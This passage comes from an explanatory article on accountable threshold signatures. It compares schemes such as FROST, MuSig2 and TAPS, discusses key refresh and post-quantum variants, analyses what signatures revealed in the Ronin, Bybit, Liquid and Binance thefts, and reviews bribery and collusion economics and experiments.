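where C(n, t) is the number of possible quorums and the brackets mean rounding up. Under the 11-of-15 rule there are 1,365 quorums. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 and eleven can distinguish 2,048, so the signature needs 11.

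MuSig2 with a list comes close to this minimum, adding one or two bytes to an ordinary Schnorr signature. Three separate signatures add 128 bytes, but the company could avoid nearly all of that by choosing another scheme. Saving space is therefore a weak reason to choose a design that doesn't identify the signers.

A TAPS needs slightly more information. Because it hides the threshold, it must be able to encode a quorum of any size, which Boneh and Komlo say takes at least n bits. That would be 5 bits for the company, but the actual signature has 6,656. Nearly all the rest are used for encryption and for proving to the bank that the hidden list is correct.

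Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out that with quorum confirmation, the signature needs only a commitment to the quorum. A typical commitment takes 32 bytes (256 bits), so it saves space over encoding the quorum itself only in groups of more than about 260 people.

### Replacing keys

Boneh, Partap and Rotem describe a thief who breaks into one signer's machine every week. Under the company's rule, he could sign payments after three weeks. Ostrovsky and Yung introduced a defence called proactive refresh, in which the holders regularly replace their key shares with new shares of the same private key. Shares from different periods can't be combined, so the thief has to steal three shares between one refresh and the next.

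In the small example, the key is 7, and Ana, Ben and Chloe hold the shares 10, 2 and 5, which lie on the line 7 + 3x modulo 11. To refresh the shares, they add a random line that passes through 0 at x = 0, such as 4x. This adds 4, 8 and 1 to their shares, which become 3, 10 and 6. Ana and Ben can still sign together, since 2·3 − 10 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. But a thief with Ana's old share and Ben's new one gets 2·10 − 10 = 10 instead of 7.

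In practice every officer contributes a random line, so nobody knows the total change. The public key stays the same, so the bank doesn't have to do anything. The officers must delete their old shares, because anyone who collects enough shares from one period can still recover the private key. If Ana leaves the company, her colleagues can remove her by not giving her a new share at a refresh.

Boneh, Partap and Rotem suggest that refreshing could have made some large thefts harder, including those from the Ronin and Multichain bridges. That depends on whether the thieves gathered the keys over more than one period.

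Separate keys can't be refreshed in this way. If a thief copies Ana's private key, the company has to replace her public key, which also changes the company's public key. In Bitcoin multisig, the company also has to move its money to a new address. Firms that guard digital assets currently regenerate all their keys and register the new public key, and the cost limits how often they do it.

Boneh, Partap and Rotem found several accountable schemes that refresh the secret keys without changing the public key, even though Ana's key is what connects a signature to her.

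One of their constructions suits groups with few possible quorums. It uses split keys that work only if every holder takes part. The company could have ten such keys, one for each quorum, and identify the signers from the key that verifies the signature. The three members of each quorum would refresh their pieces as in the example above. Each officer belongs to six quorums, so would hold six pieces. Under the 11-of-15 rule, each officer would hold 1,001 pieces.

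For larger groups, the design uses two levels of keys. All the officers share a permanent key, which works only if everyone takes part, and the bank knows its public half. Every night, the officers refresh their shares of the permanent key, generate a new set of accountable keys, and use the permanent key to sign the new public keys. A payment the next day carries that day's public keys, the permanent key's signature on them, and the quorum's signature on the order. If the company used MuSig2 with a list of signers for the orders, the public keys would take 160 bytes, the permanent key's signature 64, and the quorum's signature with its list 65, for a total of 289 bytes.

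The day's public keys are sent with every payment, so the researchers designed a scheme whose public key is a single number, Y, however many people can sign. Each officer has a different prime number, and the officer's secret key is the corresponding root of Y. With the prime 5, for example, it would be the fifth root, though the primes used in practice are enormous. The signers jointly prove that they know the root of Y corresponding to the product of their primes, and nobody knows a practical way to compute such roots from Y. The numbers in this kind of scheme usually take at least 256 bytes, so the company would do better with five 32-byte Schnorr keys, which take 160 bytes in total.

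The most practical versions adapt ordinary Schnorr and BLS multisignatures. Their signatures are the same length as the ordinary ones and nearly as fast to make and check, but these versions provide a weaker guarantee against framing.

Suppose the keys change every night and Chloe, Dev and Eve are conspiring. They copy Ana's key on Monday and Ben's on Tuesday. They can approve a payment themselves, but they want it to trace to Ana, Ben and Chloe. The stronger guarantee rules this out because they never had Ana's and Ben's keys in the same period. The weaker guarantee applies only if the traced group includes someone whose key they never obtained and who never signed the order, so it doesn't cover this case. Boneh, Partap and Rotem describe an attack showing that the practical versions don't meet the stronger guarantee.

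Even the stronger guarantee has a gap. Chloe and Dev still have their own keys from Monday, so with Ana's Monday key they can make a signature that traces to Ana, Chloe and Dev. They could do this years later, because the bank can't tell when they made the signature. The company could limit this by putting an expiry date beside each day's public keys, if the bank agreed to check the date.

All the officers also have to be online for every refresh. In an ordinary threshold scheme, an officer who misses one can catch up later, because any three colleagues have enough information to compute her new share. The same calculation lets them frame her, so an accountable scheme can't allow it. Boneh, Partap and Rotem leave refreshing with some officers offline as an open problem.

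### Exposing and hiding the approvers

Separate signatures on a blockchain show an attacker how many keys he needs, which five he can choose from, and who signs each payment. If Ana, Ben and Chloe sign nearly everything, their keys are probably on devices they use every day, while Dev's and Eve's may be in a safe. Thieves have targeted individual signers.

The company can reduce this risk by publishing the officers' keys without their names. An attacker then has to find out who owns each key, although one leaked email might be enough. He can still see the threshold, which helps him estimate whether an attack is worth the effort. Hiding both the names and the threshold would make an attack harder to plan but wouldn't make any single key harder to steal.

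Concealment is a problem for outsiders with good reasons to check how a signature was approved. Suppose a lender will finance the company only if three officers must approve every large payment. The lender can't tell from a FROST signature whether the company follows the rule or the finance director keeps the whole key on his laptop. Watching the officers set up their key shares would help only for a while, because the holders can later issue new shares with a different threshold, or to different people, without changing the public key.

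With separate keys, the lender can check that every payment carries three signatures from the registered list. It still needs other evidence that three different people hold the keys.

A TAPS lets the company disclose less. The company could show the lender the random number used to encrypt the threshold in its public key. The lender could then confirm that the threshold is three without learning who approved any payment.

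### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A large quantum computer could forge signatures under every design in the table, and the replacements take much more space. A signature under ML-DSA, NIST's lattice-based standard, takes at least 2,420 bytes, so three separate signatures take at least 7,260 bytes and eleven take at least 26,620.

A threshold version that produces one ordinary ML-DSA signature would need only 2,420 bytes for either rule. It would save 4,840 or 24,200 bytes over separate signatures, compared with 128 or 640 for Schnorr. The larger saving makes anonymity more tempting, but the extra space comes from not merging the signatures, and identifying the signers still takes only 4 or 11 bits. Boneh, Partap and Waters describe a lattice-based multisignature that does merge them, but the signers have to interact and know in advance who else is signing.

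*LaTSEC* (Arzaki, Esgin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead of identifying a signer who makes a lattice-based threshold signature fail. The kind of lattice signature it uses is valid only if its response consists of fairly small numbers. Standard key shares and Lagrange coefficients can be large, so the combiner can't safely inspect one signer's response as it can in FROST. Earlier designs get around this with long proofs, extra messages, or hundreds of kilobytes of key material per signer. LaTSEC gives each signer one share made of small numbers. In the version for 60 signers, a share takes 14.3 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), and the combiner tests each signer's response against a 24 KiB public key.

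The signature takes up to 42.6 KiB, three to four times as much as in several competing designs. Signing is fairly quick. Each signer computes for 7.6 milliseconds over three rounds, combining the responses takes 33 milliseconds, and verifying the signature takes less than one. But the design needs a trusted dealer and a very large quorum. One version has 60 signers, at least 46 of whom must take part in signing, and is secure against only 6 corrupt signers. The other has 40 signers and requires 26, so neither suits a company with five officers.

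LaTSEC also doesn't give reliable evidence of who approved. Its signed message includes a list of participants, but a group large enough to sign can reconstruct the private key and sign a false list, much as a FROST quorum can. Even an accurate list includes people who contributed nothing to the final signature. In tests with 46 participants, an average of only 23 contributed to it, although all 46 had to stay online and pass the checks.

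In *QUASI*, Ioffe and Malkhi (2026) try to list signers more efficiently. Their method is for large groups, such as blockchain validators, that have already agreed on a statement and want to prove this to outsiders. It uses hash-based signatures, which authenticate each small piece of a digest separately, but each member authenticates only some of the pieces.

A 256-bit digest is 32 bytes long. An error-correcting code expands it to 96 bytes, so that the encodings of any two different digests differ in at least 65 places. If the honest members together authenticate at least 32 places, an attacker can't substitute another digest without contradicting at least one of them. With 310 members, of whom up to 103 may be corrupt, each member needs to authenticate only three randomly chosen places, with a negligible chance of failure.

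Ioffe and Malkhi count this as a saving of more than ten times, since each member authenticates 3 pieces instead of 32. Their count leaves out the two checksum pieces that each contribution also needs. With those included, and at 32 bytes per piece, a contribution shrinks from 34 × 32 = 1,088 bytes to 5 × 32 = 160, which is closer to a sevenfold saving. Small groups save far less, and in a group of 22, each member has to authenticate 21 pieces, a saving of about a third.

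QUASI also assumes that honest members sign only one agreed statement in each context, and they can use each key only once. A contribution authenticates only some pieces of the statement, so it is not a full signature on it. If Ana authenticates three one-byte pieces of a payment order, about one in 17 million other orders will have the same three, and a laptop could soon find one. She could then claim that she had approved that order instead. With 21 pieces, finding such an order would be infeasible. Authenticating fewer pieces therefore saves more but weakens the evidence against each signer.

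## What did the signatures reveal after real thefts?

Identifying a quorum usually takes only a few bytes, so a company's choice of design depends more on how much knowing who signed would help after a theft. Several large cryptocurrency thefts provide some evidence. In the best documented of them, the signatures were valid, and the causes were found in laptops, servers and software.

### Ronin and Bybit

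Ronin is a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity. In 2022, thieves took about $625 million from its bridge, a service that holds money on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another. Any five of the bridge's nine validators could approve a withdrawal, and the thieves used five validators' keys.

Each validator had its own key, so investigators could tell from the signatures which five of the nine keys had been used. To learn whether the owner or a thief had used a key, they still needed other evidence, such as traces on the computer that held it.

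The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows how misleading the signers' names could be on their own. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from a Bybit multisig wallet. It was a cold wallet, meaning its keys were normally kept offline. The signers viewed transfers in Safe{Wallet}, a program for managing multisig wallets, and approved them with hardware devices.

*Binance*, a Live Trading News article that promotes a vendor's security products, quotes Safe's forensic review. According to the review, the attackers compromised a Safe developer's machine and used it to propose a disguised malicious transaction. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said the signers' screens "showed the correct address". The signers unknowingly signed a different transaction from the one they saw.

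The signatures correctly identified the keys, so Bybit knew whose devices to examine and whom to ask about what their screens had shown. But the same people would have left the same kind of signatures if they had conspired to rob the exchange. The evidence that the signers had been deceived came from their own accounts and from a machine that belonged to none of them. The FBI blamed North Korea and called the hacking activity TraderTraitor.

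If malware deceived Ana, Ben and Chloe in the same way, the multisignature on the $2 million payment would identify three victims of the fraud. That would still help investigators, who could start with those three officers' devices, where the malware may have left traces, rather than with Dev's or Eve's.

### The Liquid Federation

On 6 September 2026, an attacker took about 4,000 bitcoins, then worth $320 million, from Liquid, a network for moving bitcoin quickly and privately. Blockstream, the company that built the network, says in its notice *Liquid Security Incident* (2026) that nobody had compromised any keys, including the one used to request the withdrawal.

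Users deposit bitcoin in a shared wallet and receive the same amount of L-BTC, a token on Liquid's own blockchain. To withdraw, they destroy the L-BTC and the wallet releases the bitcoin. Fifteen companies from a larger federation each operate a "functionary", which holds one of the wallet's fifteen keys. Any eleven functionaries can release the bitcoin.

According to Sawinyh (2026), in *Liquid Network*, the functionaries sign only if the bitcoin is going to an address on an approved list or back to the federation, and a matching amount of L-BTC has been destroyed. The list is meant to stop a thief from sending the money to himself even if he takes over eleven functionaries. Any change to the list takes three days. Most users aren't on it, so they withdraw through a member that is, such as SideSwap.

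The attacker got around all this by creating L-BTC out of nothing. Liquid hides transaction amounts inside commitments, and anyone can check that the hidden amounts going in equal those coming out. This check isn't enough by itself, because someone could spend 10 units and create two outputs, one of 4,010 and one of −4,000 (Narula, 2026). These add up to 10, but the sender can abandon the negative output and keep the other. Each output therefore comes with a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden amount isn't negative.

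Range proofs are slow to check, so Liquid's software, called Elements, keeps a record of the ones it has already accepted. According to Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack*, the software labelled each accepted proof by joining four values end to end, including the proof and the hidden amount, and hashing the result. Nothing marked where one value stopped and the next started, so two different sets of values could get the same label, just as "12" followed by "3" and "1" followed by "23" both give "123".

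According to CertiK's *Liquid Network Incident Analysis*, the attacker first submitted transactions to fill the software's memory with suitable entries. The fraudulent transaction then matched one of these entries, so the software relied on the earlier check and accepted it. Bitquery found 68 copies of a single range proof that the attacker had planted over 14 hours, probably so that every computer on the network would have it in memory.

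The attacker sent 4,000 of the new L-BTC to SideSwap. According to The Block's *Liquid Network attacker returns 3,400 BTC after bug fix* (2026), SideSwap destroyed them in the usual way and the federation paid out 3,996 bitcoins. Both of the functionaries' checks passed. The payment came 36 minutes after the fake coins were created.

### Eleven signatures from machines

The payment drew on 83 deposits in the shared wallet. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network* reports that each had exactly 11 valid signatures. The signatures identify 11 of the wallet's 15 keys, but an investigator needs a separate list to match the keys to companies.

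The signatures don't show why the other four keys weren't used. One functionary might have rejected the payment, another might have been offline, and two might have responded after eleven others had signed. The signatures would be the same whatever the reasons, so they can't be used to credit anyone with spotting the fraud.

There is also little reason to think that people at eleven companies considered and approved the payment. Blockstream's *What is the Liquid Federation?* describes functionaries as specialised servers with tamper-proof hardware for their keys. Finance.ua's *«Хороші хакери» вивели майже всі резерви Liquid Network на $320 млн* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that this hardware signed the withdrawal automatically.

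The signatures that followed fit that description. According to Sawinyh's reconstruction, the functionaries signed two more batches of small withdrawals that afternoon, the second more than two hours after 95% of the money had gone. A person who had just approved the largest withdrawal would probably have looked at the balance before approving another.

According to the summary of Blockstream's 23 September assessment in Learn Bitcoin's *Liquid Federation*, the functionaries accepted the fake coins because of the bug in their shared software, then signed the release of the bitcoin. The signers were therefore machines applying rules. The signing hardware followed its rules correctly, and the mistake came from the software that decided which coins were genuine.

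A threshold of eleven protects against one dishonest or compromised signer because the others can refuse, but it doesn't help when they all rely on the same faulty software. Narula points out that even 100,000 functionaries wouldn't have made a meaningful difference. The company would have this problem if Ana, Ben and Chloe each let the same program approve any order that passed its checks, because all three signatures would depend on a single judgement.

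Some of Liquid's computers rejected the fake coins. Gizmodo (2026) reports that they were apparently running official versions of the software without the bug, while the computers involved in withdrawals had a newer version. Narula suggests that programmers may have introduced the bug while trying to fix a different one. One of the computers that rejected the block belonged to Mempool.space, a federation member that runs a public website for tracking transactions, but this didn't stop the functionaries from paying.

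It was therefore more useful for investigators to know which software each functionary was running than which eleven had signed. The signers' names could show whose computers to check first, but the signatures didn't include the software versions.

### Finding the fake coins

Liquid hides transaction amounts, which made the theft harder to trace to its source. On a blockchain with visible amounts, 4,000 new coins would have shown up in the total supply, but on Liquid they were inside commitments that looked like any others.

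Writing on the day of the theft, Sawinyh identified the block where the attack began but not the transaction that had created the coins. He pointed to one that combined 64 inputs. Bitquery later traced the coins to a single-input transaction in the same block. That transaction's range proof was 4,234 bytes long, while the attacker's other range proofs were 4,174 bytes.

After the theft, honest users still held about 4,200 L-BTC, but only about 197 bitcoins were left in the wallet. Liquid still looked fully backed in the official accounts on Blockstream's website, which also put the supply of L-BTC at about 197. The website calculated the supply by subtracting withdrawals from deposits, and it had counted the destruction of the fake coins as a withdrawal.

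The first public warning came from an independent researcher almost four hours after the payment. Liquid's own announcement followed two hours later.

### Who was responsible for Liquid's loss?

Learn Bitcoin's summary of Blockstream's assessment gives two causes: the bug in the shared software, and SideSwap paying out automatically instead of holding the bitcoin for someone to check. Neither cause depends on which eleven functionaries signed.

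SideSwap at first said that the coins came from a bug in Elements and that its own systems were not to blame. Narula reports that SideSwap later acknowledged it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals, and that it returned its fee of about 4 bitcoins to the federation.

Narula also asks who might be sued if users lose money. Possible targets include the federation's members, a regulated exchange that supported Liquid, and Blockstream, whose website promised that the amount of L-BTC would always match the bitcoin held. Blockstream also operates one of the fifteen functionaries, according to Protos' *Adam Back says Liquid BTC is collateralized after dashboard problem*. A court might care whether Blockstream's key was among the eleven that signed, but its role in supplying the faulty software, which the signatures don't show, seems more important.

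The attacker called himself a group of "whitehats", people who look for security flaws and report them, and returned 3,400 bitcoins the next day. He kept about 598 and demanded that Blockstream pay a 10% reward. Crypto Valley Journal's *Adam Back's Blockstream fights for USD 50 million after Liquid hack* (2026) reports that Blockstream refused and called the episode theft. On 10 October, by Learn Bitcoin's figures, the wallet held 3,632 bitcoins to back 4,235 L-BTC, and users still couldn't withdraw.

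Signatures were more useful in the negotiations. The attacker wrote to Blockstream by attaching messages to Bitcoin transactions from the wallet that held the stolen coins. The signatures on those transactions showed Blockstream that it was talking to whoever controlled the coins, but not who that was.

An impostor twice posed as Blockstream and asked the attacker to send the money to a different address, but neither message was signed. Bitquery checked Blockstream's signed replies against the company's published key and found them genuine. A signature is well suited to showing whether a message came from Blockstream's key, which was all the attacker needed to know. It is less suited to showing whether eleven companies meant to give away $320 million.

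### Multichain and Binance

Multichain was another bridge, but its key was split into shares held on several machines. After money disappeared from it in 2023, one person was reported to have controlled all the machines. If so, the threshold gave little protection against that person or anyone who gained the same access.

Even an identifiable signature would have listed only several machines, which an outsider might have taken for independent approvers. Someone still had to find out who controlled the machines, for example from the hosting company's account records.

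The theft from Binance, another cryptocurrency exchange, was far larger. On 29 October 2026, an attacker took about $6.3 billion, by the company's estimate. Live Trading News reports that the analytics firm TRM Labs counted $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, while its competitor Chainalysis valued the stolen funds at $5.9 billion at the time of the theft. The attacker moved most of the money out in about 20 minutes.

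Binance said it had found "no evidence of any wallet private key leak". Its initial investigation suggested that the attacker had used an engineer's laptop to reach part of its internal software and submit unauthorised withdrawals. TRM found that wallets with different types of keys and signing schemes all produced valid signatures within about half an hour. TRM thinks the attacker could most likely make Binance's signing system sign anything.

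It is unclear which of these wallets used threshold signatures. A signature from a split key looks like any other, so an outside investigator would need Binance's internal records to find out.

If one of the wallets did have a split key and its signatures identified the quorum, investigators would have learned which machines formed the signing quorum. But if nobody had authorised the withdrawals, there was no approval quorum to find. If TRM is right, the machines were signing requests that reached them through the normal system, and the trail led back from there to the internal software and the laptop. Knowing which machines signed would have been more useful if the attacker had broken into a few of them and copied their key shares.

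Investigators could at least ask Bybit's signers what they had seen, but at Binance they had to rely on logs and on what the attacker left behind. Co-chief executive Richard Teng said the attacker "did not simply use one engineer's permissions", which suggests the laptop's owner may be only a small part of the explanation.

TRM attributed the theft to TraderTraitor with high confidence, and Chainalysis also blamed North Korea. As of 30 October, Binance had not named a culprit and no government had confirmed the link. Binance promised to cover all the losses from its emergency fund and its own money. It could repay customers without establishing who was at fault, but deciding whether to discipline an employee would require much more evidence.

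### Thefts that bypass the quorum

A thief may not need a signature on each payment if he can get one that hands over control of the wallet. In the Binance theft, the attacker used an Ethereum feature called EIP-7702, which lets the holder of an account's key sign a delegation that makes the account run a particular program. If the program accepts the attacker's commands, he can move the money without another signature from the key holder.

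TRM found that the attacker submitted 50 such delegations in one transaction, each with a valid signature from a Binance hot wallet, a wallet kept online for everyday payments. Three minutes and 24 seconds later, the attacker took the hot wallet's entire balance, including 167,464 ether, Ethereum's currency. The wallet also had permission to operate a separate Binance account, from which the attacker took about $823 million more. TRM recommends that signing systems refuse unexpected delegations and treat a request for many at once as a sign of a break-in.

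In November 2026, a thief reportedly drained a Safe multisig wallet through a delegated permission. The transfer didn't require the wallet's usual number of signatures, so there was no quorum to identify. In such a case, the owners' signatures could show at most who set up the permission, and only if the owners did so themselves.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe sign a standing permission that lets the purchasing agent pay for routine supplies on its own. They mean to limit it to $50,000 per payment, but a mistake in the wording leaves the limit out. A year later, someone takes over the agent and sends himself $2 million. No officer approves that payment, and raising the threshold to five out of five wouldn't stop it.

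If the officers used a multisignature for the permission, the board can find out who granted it. It can then ask them who wrote the wording, whether they read it, and why nobody reviewed it for a year.

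## Does naming approvers make them less willing to collude?

In most of the thefts above, the people whose keys signed had not agreed to the theft. Naming signers could matter more when the officers are tempted to steal, because it might deter some from joining a fraud. Micali and colleagues warn that removing accountability for signatures "may actually encourage cheating". The effect depends on what an officer stands to gain and lose.

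Ana profits from joining a fraud if

g > p·L,

where g is her share of the money, L is the penalty she would suffer, and p is the chance that she is identified and punished.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe plan to split the $2 million equally, so g is about $667,000. Ana thinks that losing her job, repaying the money and perhaps going to prison would be as bad as losing $3 million. She should refuse if p is above 22%.

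Ana is punished only if someone discovers the fraud and connects it to her. If half of such frauds are discovered and the signature identifies her, p is about 50% and her expected loss is $1.5 million. If the signature is anonymous and other evidence identifies her in only one in five discovered frauds, p is 10% and her expected loss is $300,000. With these invented numbers, Ana joins only if the signature is anonymous, so Micali and colleagues are right.

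But if only one fraud in five is discovered, Ana's expected loss is $600,000 even when the signature names her, which is still less than she would gain. The company would then do better to improve its audits.

A named approver may also escape punishment. Ana can say that the purchasing agent's summary fooled her, as it might have fooled an honest officer. If half the frauds are discovered and this excuse works half the time, p falls from 50% to 25%, which is barely enough to deter her.

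The formula leaves out conscience, and plenty of officers would refuse whatever the odds.

### Five suspects at 60%

If an anonymous signature is the only evidence, each officer is 60% likely to have signed, because each belongs to six of the ten possible quorums.

If the board dismisses Ana on this basis, there is a 40% chance that she is innocent. It also has no reason to pick Ana over Dev, since the figure is the same for both. Civil courts often ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Taken literally, 60% would meet that test for each of the five officers, although two of them certainly didn't sign.

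An officer who relies on the signature's anonymity also relies on her colleagues being unable to prove that they didn't sign. If Eve proves that she was on a flight without her signing device, the chance that each of the other four signed rises to 75%. If Dev then proves the same, the board has identified all three signers.

The board could instead cancel all five bonuses, but that would be unfair and may not deter the officers very well. Suppose Ana expects Dev to take her place if she refuses. The fraud will happen anyway, so she will lose her bonus whether or not she signs. Collective punishment gives her a reason to refuse only if she thinks her refusal might stop the payment, whereas a penalty for signing gives her one even if somebody else is ready to replace her.

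### A signature as a receipt

Naming signers can also help a corrupt supplier. If he bribes Ana to approve a payment, a signature that names her proves to him that she signed. Without that proof, she could take his money, refuse to sign, and claim that she had.

Secret ballots create the same difficulty for vote buyers. In 1881 Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) wrote that bribery had been rampant when elections were open, and hoped that secret ballots had largely reduced it. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) quotes him in an economic analysis of how an outsider can corrupt a committee and when secret voting makes this more expensive.

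In Dal Bó's example, three neighbours own a green area and a developer wants to buy it cheaply. The sale would make each neighbour worse off by θ, and it needs two votes out of three. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus θ if that vote turns out to be decisive.

Each neighbour now does better by voting yes. If the other two vote the same way, his vote can't change the outcome, so he may as well take the penny. If they split, his vote decides the outcome, but the developer covers his loss. All three therefore vote yes, and since no single vote was decisive, the developer gets the land for three pennies.

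The trick works on a committee of any size under any rule short of unanimity, but the developer must be able to see how each person voted. If the votes are secret, he can base payment only on the result and has to offer two neighbours slightly more than θ each. The price is the same if votes are public but he can offer only a flat payment for each yes. In this model, secrecy therefore raises the price only for a briber who could otherwise pay differently for decisive votes.

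Dal Bó then adds a penalty for supporting a bad proposal. When votes are public, the penalty falls only on members who voted yes. When votes are secret, the people the committee represents punish its members collectively, by replacing all of them after a bad decision.

The same reasoning applies to the company. Suppose a supplier wants the officers to approve a bad $2 million contract that would cost each of them $100,000, perhaps because they own shares in the company. Let e be the expected penalty for approving it, meaning the chance of punishment times its size. If the supplier can see who approves, he can either pay three officers θ + e each, or pay all five e each and promise θ only for decisive approvals. If he can't see who approves, he has only the first option. The table shows the cheapest option, ignoring pennies.

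| Expected penalty (e) | Approvers named | Approvers hidden, all five punished | Approvers hidden, nobody punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | almost nothing | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $20,000 | $100,000 | $360,000 | $300,000 |
| $60,000 | $300,000 | $480,000 | $300,000 |
| $150,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 | $300,000 |
| $300,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $300,000 |

If the company names its approvers but never punishes them, it gives the supplier proof that the people he bribed approved, and gains nothing in return. Once the expected penalty passes $60,000, bribery costs more when approvers are named than when they are hidden and nobody is punished. Ana's expected loss in the earlier example was $1.5 million, so the expected penalty at a company that investigates seriously is well above $60,000.

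Naming the approvers never makes bribery more expensive than hiding them and punishing all five. But if they are named, the company doesn't have to punish Dev and Eve for something they didn't do. Dal Bó makes a similar point about legislatures. If voters can see how each member voted, they can remove the corrupt members and keep the honest ones, which should make the legislature more honest over time.

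The supplier would find the cheap offer harder to use on this company than on the neighbours, because the offer depends on spare approvals and the company's software normally stops collecting them at three. He would have to get all five officers to sign, or at least convince each of them that the others were ready to. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses a similar real attempt by the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa. According to testimony, he seems to have tried to persuade jurors that he had already bought the jury. A juror who believes this expects his own vote to make little difference, so he may sell it for less.

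Dal Bó's analysis also suggests that the company could defend itself by letting any officer with doubts about a payment require all five signatures. Every approval would then be decisive, so the supplier would have to compensate all five in full. But any officer could then block any payment.

### When a colluder can prove it anyway

The supplier may be able to work out who approved the contract even though a FROST signature doesn't by itself show who signed. If he has bribed Ana, Ben and Chloe, and is sure that Dev and Eve would never approve it, he knows that all three signed when the $2 million arrives.

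The supplier has more trouble if the payment could have gone through honestly. Suppose he bribes only Ana and hopes that the agent's summary will fool two of her colleagues. When the money arrives, Ana may have signed, or three deceived officers may have signed without her. With only the 60% figure to go on, the supplier doesn't know whether he owes her anything.

Ana may be able to prove to the supplier that she signed. As a signer, she receives the list of all the signers' nonce commitments. She can give the supplier this list, her signature share and her public verification share. He can check that the list produces the R in the finished signature and that her share is valid. An officer who didn't sign should find it infeasible to invent a suitable list afterwards, because FROST's binding factors, which protect the officers from forgery across parallel sessions, depend on the whole list.

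The company could use signing devices that never release these values, but Ana could still film her screen while she approves the payment. She could also lend the supplier her device and password so he can approve it himself. A polling station makes this difficult by sending each voter into a booth alone, but nobody supervises Ana when she approves a payment from her kitchen.

Dal Bó considers a briber who has a spy inside a secret vote and concludes that a public vote would be strictly better. The briber already knows how everyone voted, so secrecy only keeps the information from people who might punish the voters. The company is in this position if Ana can prove to the supplier that she signed but the board can't find out.

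The company can't count on a TAPS to stop Ana from selling proof that she signed. The signature hides the signers' names from the supplier, but signers who keep their random numbers may be able to prove that they took part. The advantage of a TAPS over FROST is that the board can also find out who signed.

### Does a second approver reduce bribery?

Dal Bó's model assumes that committee members calculate perfectly, which real people don't do. Several economists have tested how people behave when a corrupt deal needs more than one person's consent. Companies and governments often require two people to approve a decision (the four-eyes principle), hoping that an honest colleague will stop a corrupt one.

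*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich, who stayed in the same groups for ten rounds. In each round, one player could send a bribe of up to 12 units to an official, who received three times the amount sent. The official could keep the money and do nothing, or spend 4 units on a favour that gave the briber 16 and cost outsiders 24. In some sessions the outsiders were other participants, and in others the damage reduced a donation to Doctors without Borders.

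Some bribers faced one official and others faced two, who had to agree. If the two still disagreed after an online chat, the honest choice took effect. If each official alone would have granted the favour a quarter of the time, and the two decided independently, requiring both to agree would have cut that to about 6%.

Single officials completed a corrupt deal in 25% of cases, compared with 47% for pairs in which each official received the full bribe. When pairs had to split the bribe, the rate was 42%. When the bribe was large, pairs granted favours much more often than single officials did, which encouraged bribers to keep paying. Schikora analysed the chat messages and found that the wish to maximise profit crowded out arguments about the harm to others.

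A similar experiment, *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015), also found more corruption among both bribers and the people they bribed when groups made the decisions. Its dataset, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students in Germany and China.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, tested the effect of requiring two people on the briber's side to agree on a bribe. The requirement made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

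One possible reason for the conflicting results is that Schikora's officials could talk to each other, while the bribers in the 2019 experiment couldn't. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested this explanation with 177 people. It is a student seminar paper whose participants played for snacks instead of money, so it deserves less weight. Each official accepted about half of the bribes offered, with or without a chat. But the briber needed both officials to accept, and they did so 41% of the time when they could chat and 25% when they couldn't, because the chat helped them reach the same decision.

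Ana, Ben and Chloe can call one another to arrange a corrupt deal, so the company shouldn't assume that requiring three approvals instead of one makes such a deal much less likely, at least when the officers trust one another.

These experiments varied how many people decided, but not whether they could be identified. Schikora's participants stayed anonymous throughout, and the game had no risk of detection, only a fixed cost of 4 units for granting a favour. The results are evidence against relying on a high threshold alone, but they don't show whether naming the participants would have deterred the pairs.

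### Does the risk of exposure reduce bribery?

Other bribery experiments did vary the risk of getting caught. Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) added a small chance that a corrupt pair would be thrown out of the experiment without pay. This significantly reduced corruption, even though participants typically underestimated the chance of discovery. People may therefore respond to a severe penalty more strongly than the formula p·L predicts.

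*The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor who could report it was present. The paper attributes the fall to participants' belief that the monitor would expose them.

This supports the idea behind naming approvers, but a monitor notices the bribe and reports it, whereas the names on a payment order stay in a file until someone else becomes suspicious. Experiments with monitors therefore probably overstate how much naming approvers would deter collusion in a company that rarely audits its payments.

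### How being named affects honest officers

Most approvals involve no bribe, and naming approvers may change how honest officers decide. In *Decision Making in Committees*, Levy (2007) models committee members who want to look competent. When individual votes are secret, outsiders judge each member by the group's decision, and members tend to vote for the outcome the voting rule already favors. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often than they would in public.

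In this model, named officers are sometimes less cautious than anonymous ones. If the company required four approvals out of five, its officers might reject more of the agent's proposals when they were anonymous. Levy also finds that a secret vote with the right voting rule can produce better decisions than a public one.

Unlike a public vote, a signature names only the people who approved. If Chloe approves a fraudulent payment, her name is on it, but no signature shows when she ignores a legitimate one. An officer who worries about blame can wait for three colleagues to sign, and if all five officers do this, legitimate suppliers get paid late. This caution comes from recording approvals but not refusals, so Levy's result doesn't rule it out.

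Naming can also encourage conformity. A companion article, *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts* (Levy, 2007), raises the concern that people whose votes are public will hide what they privately think. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) tested a related model in a laboratory with three levels of transparency. Greater transparency made committees worse at pooling what their members knew, in both discussion and voting, and produced very different error rates from secrecy.

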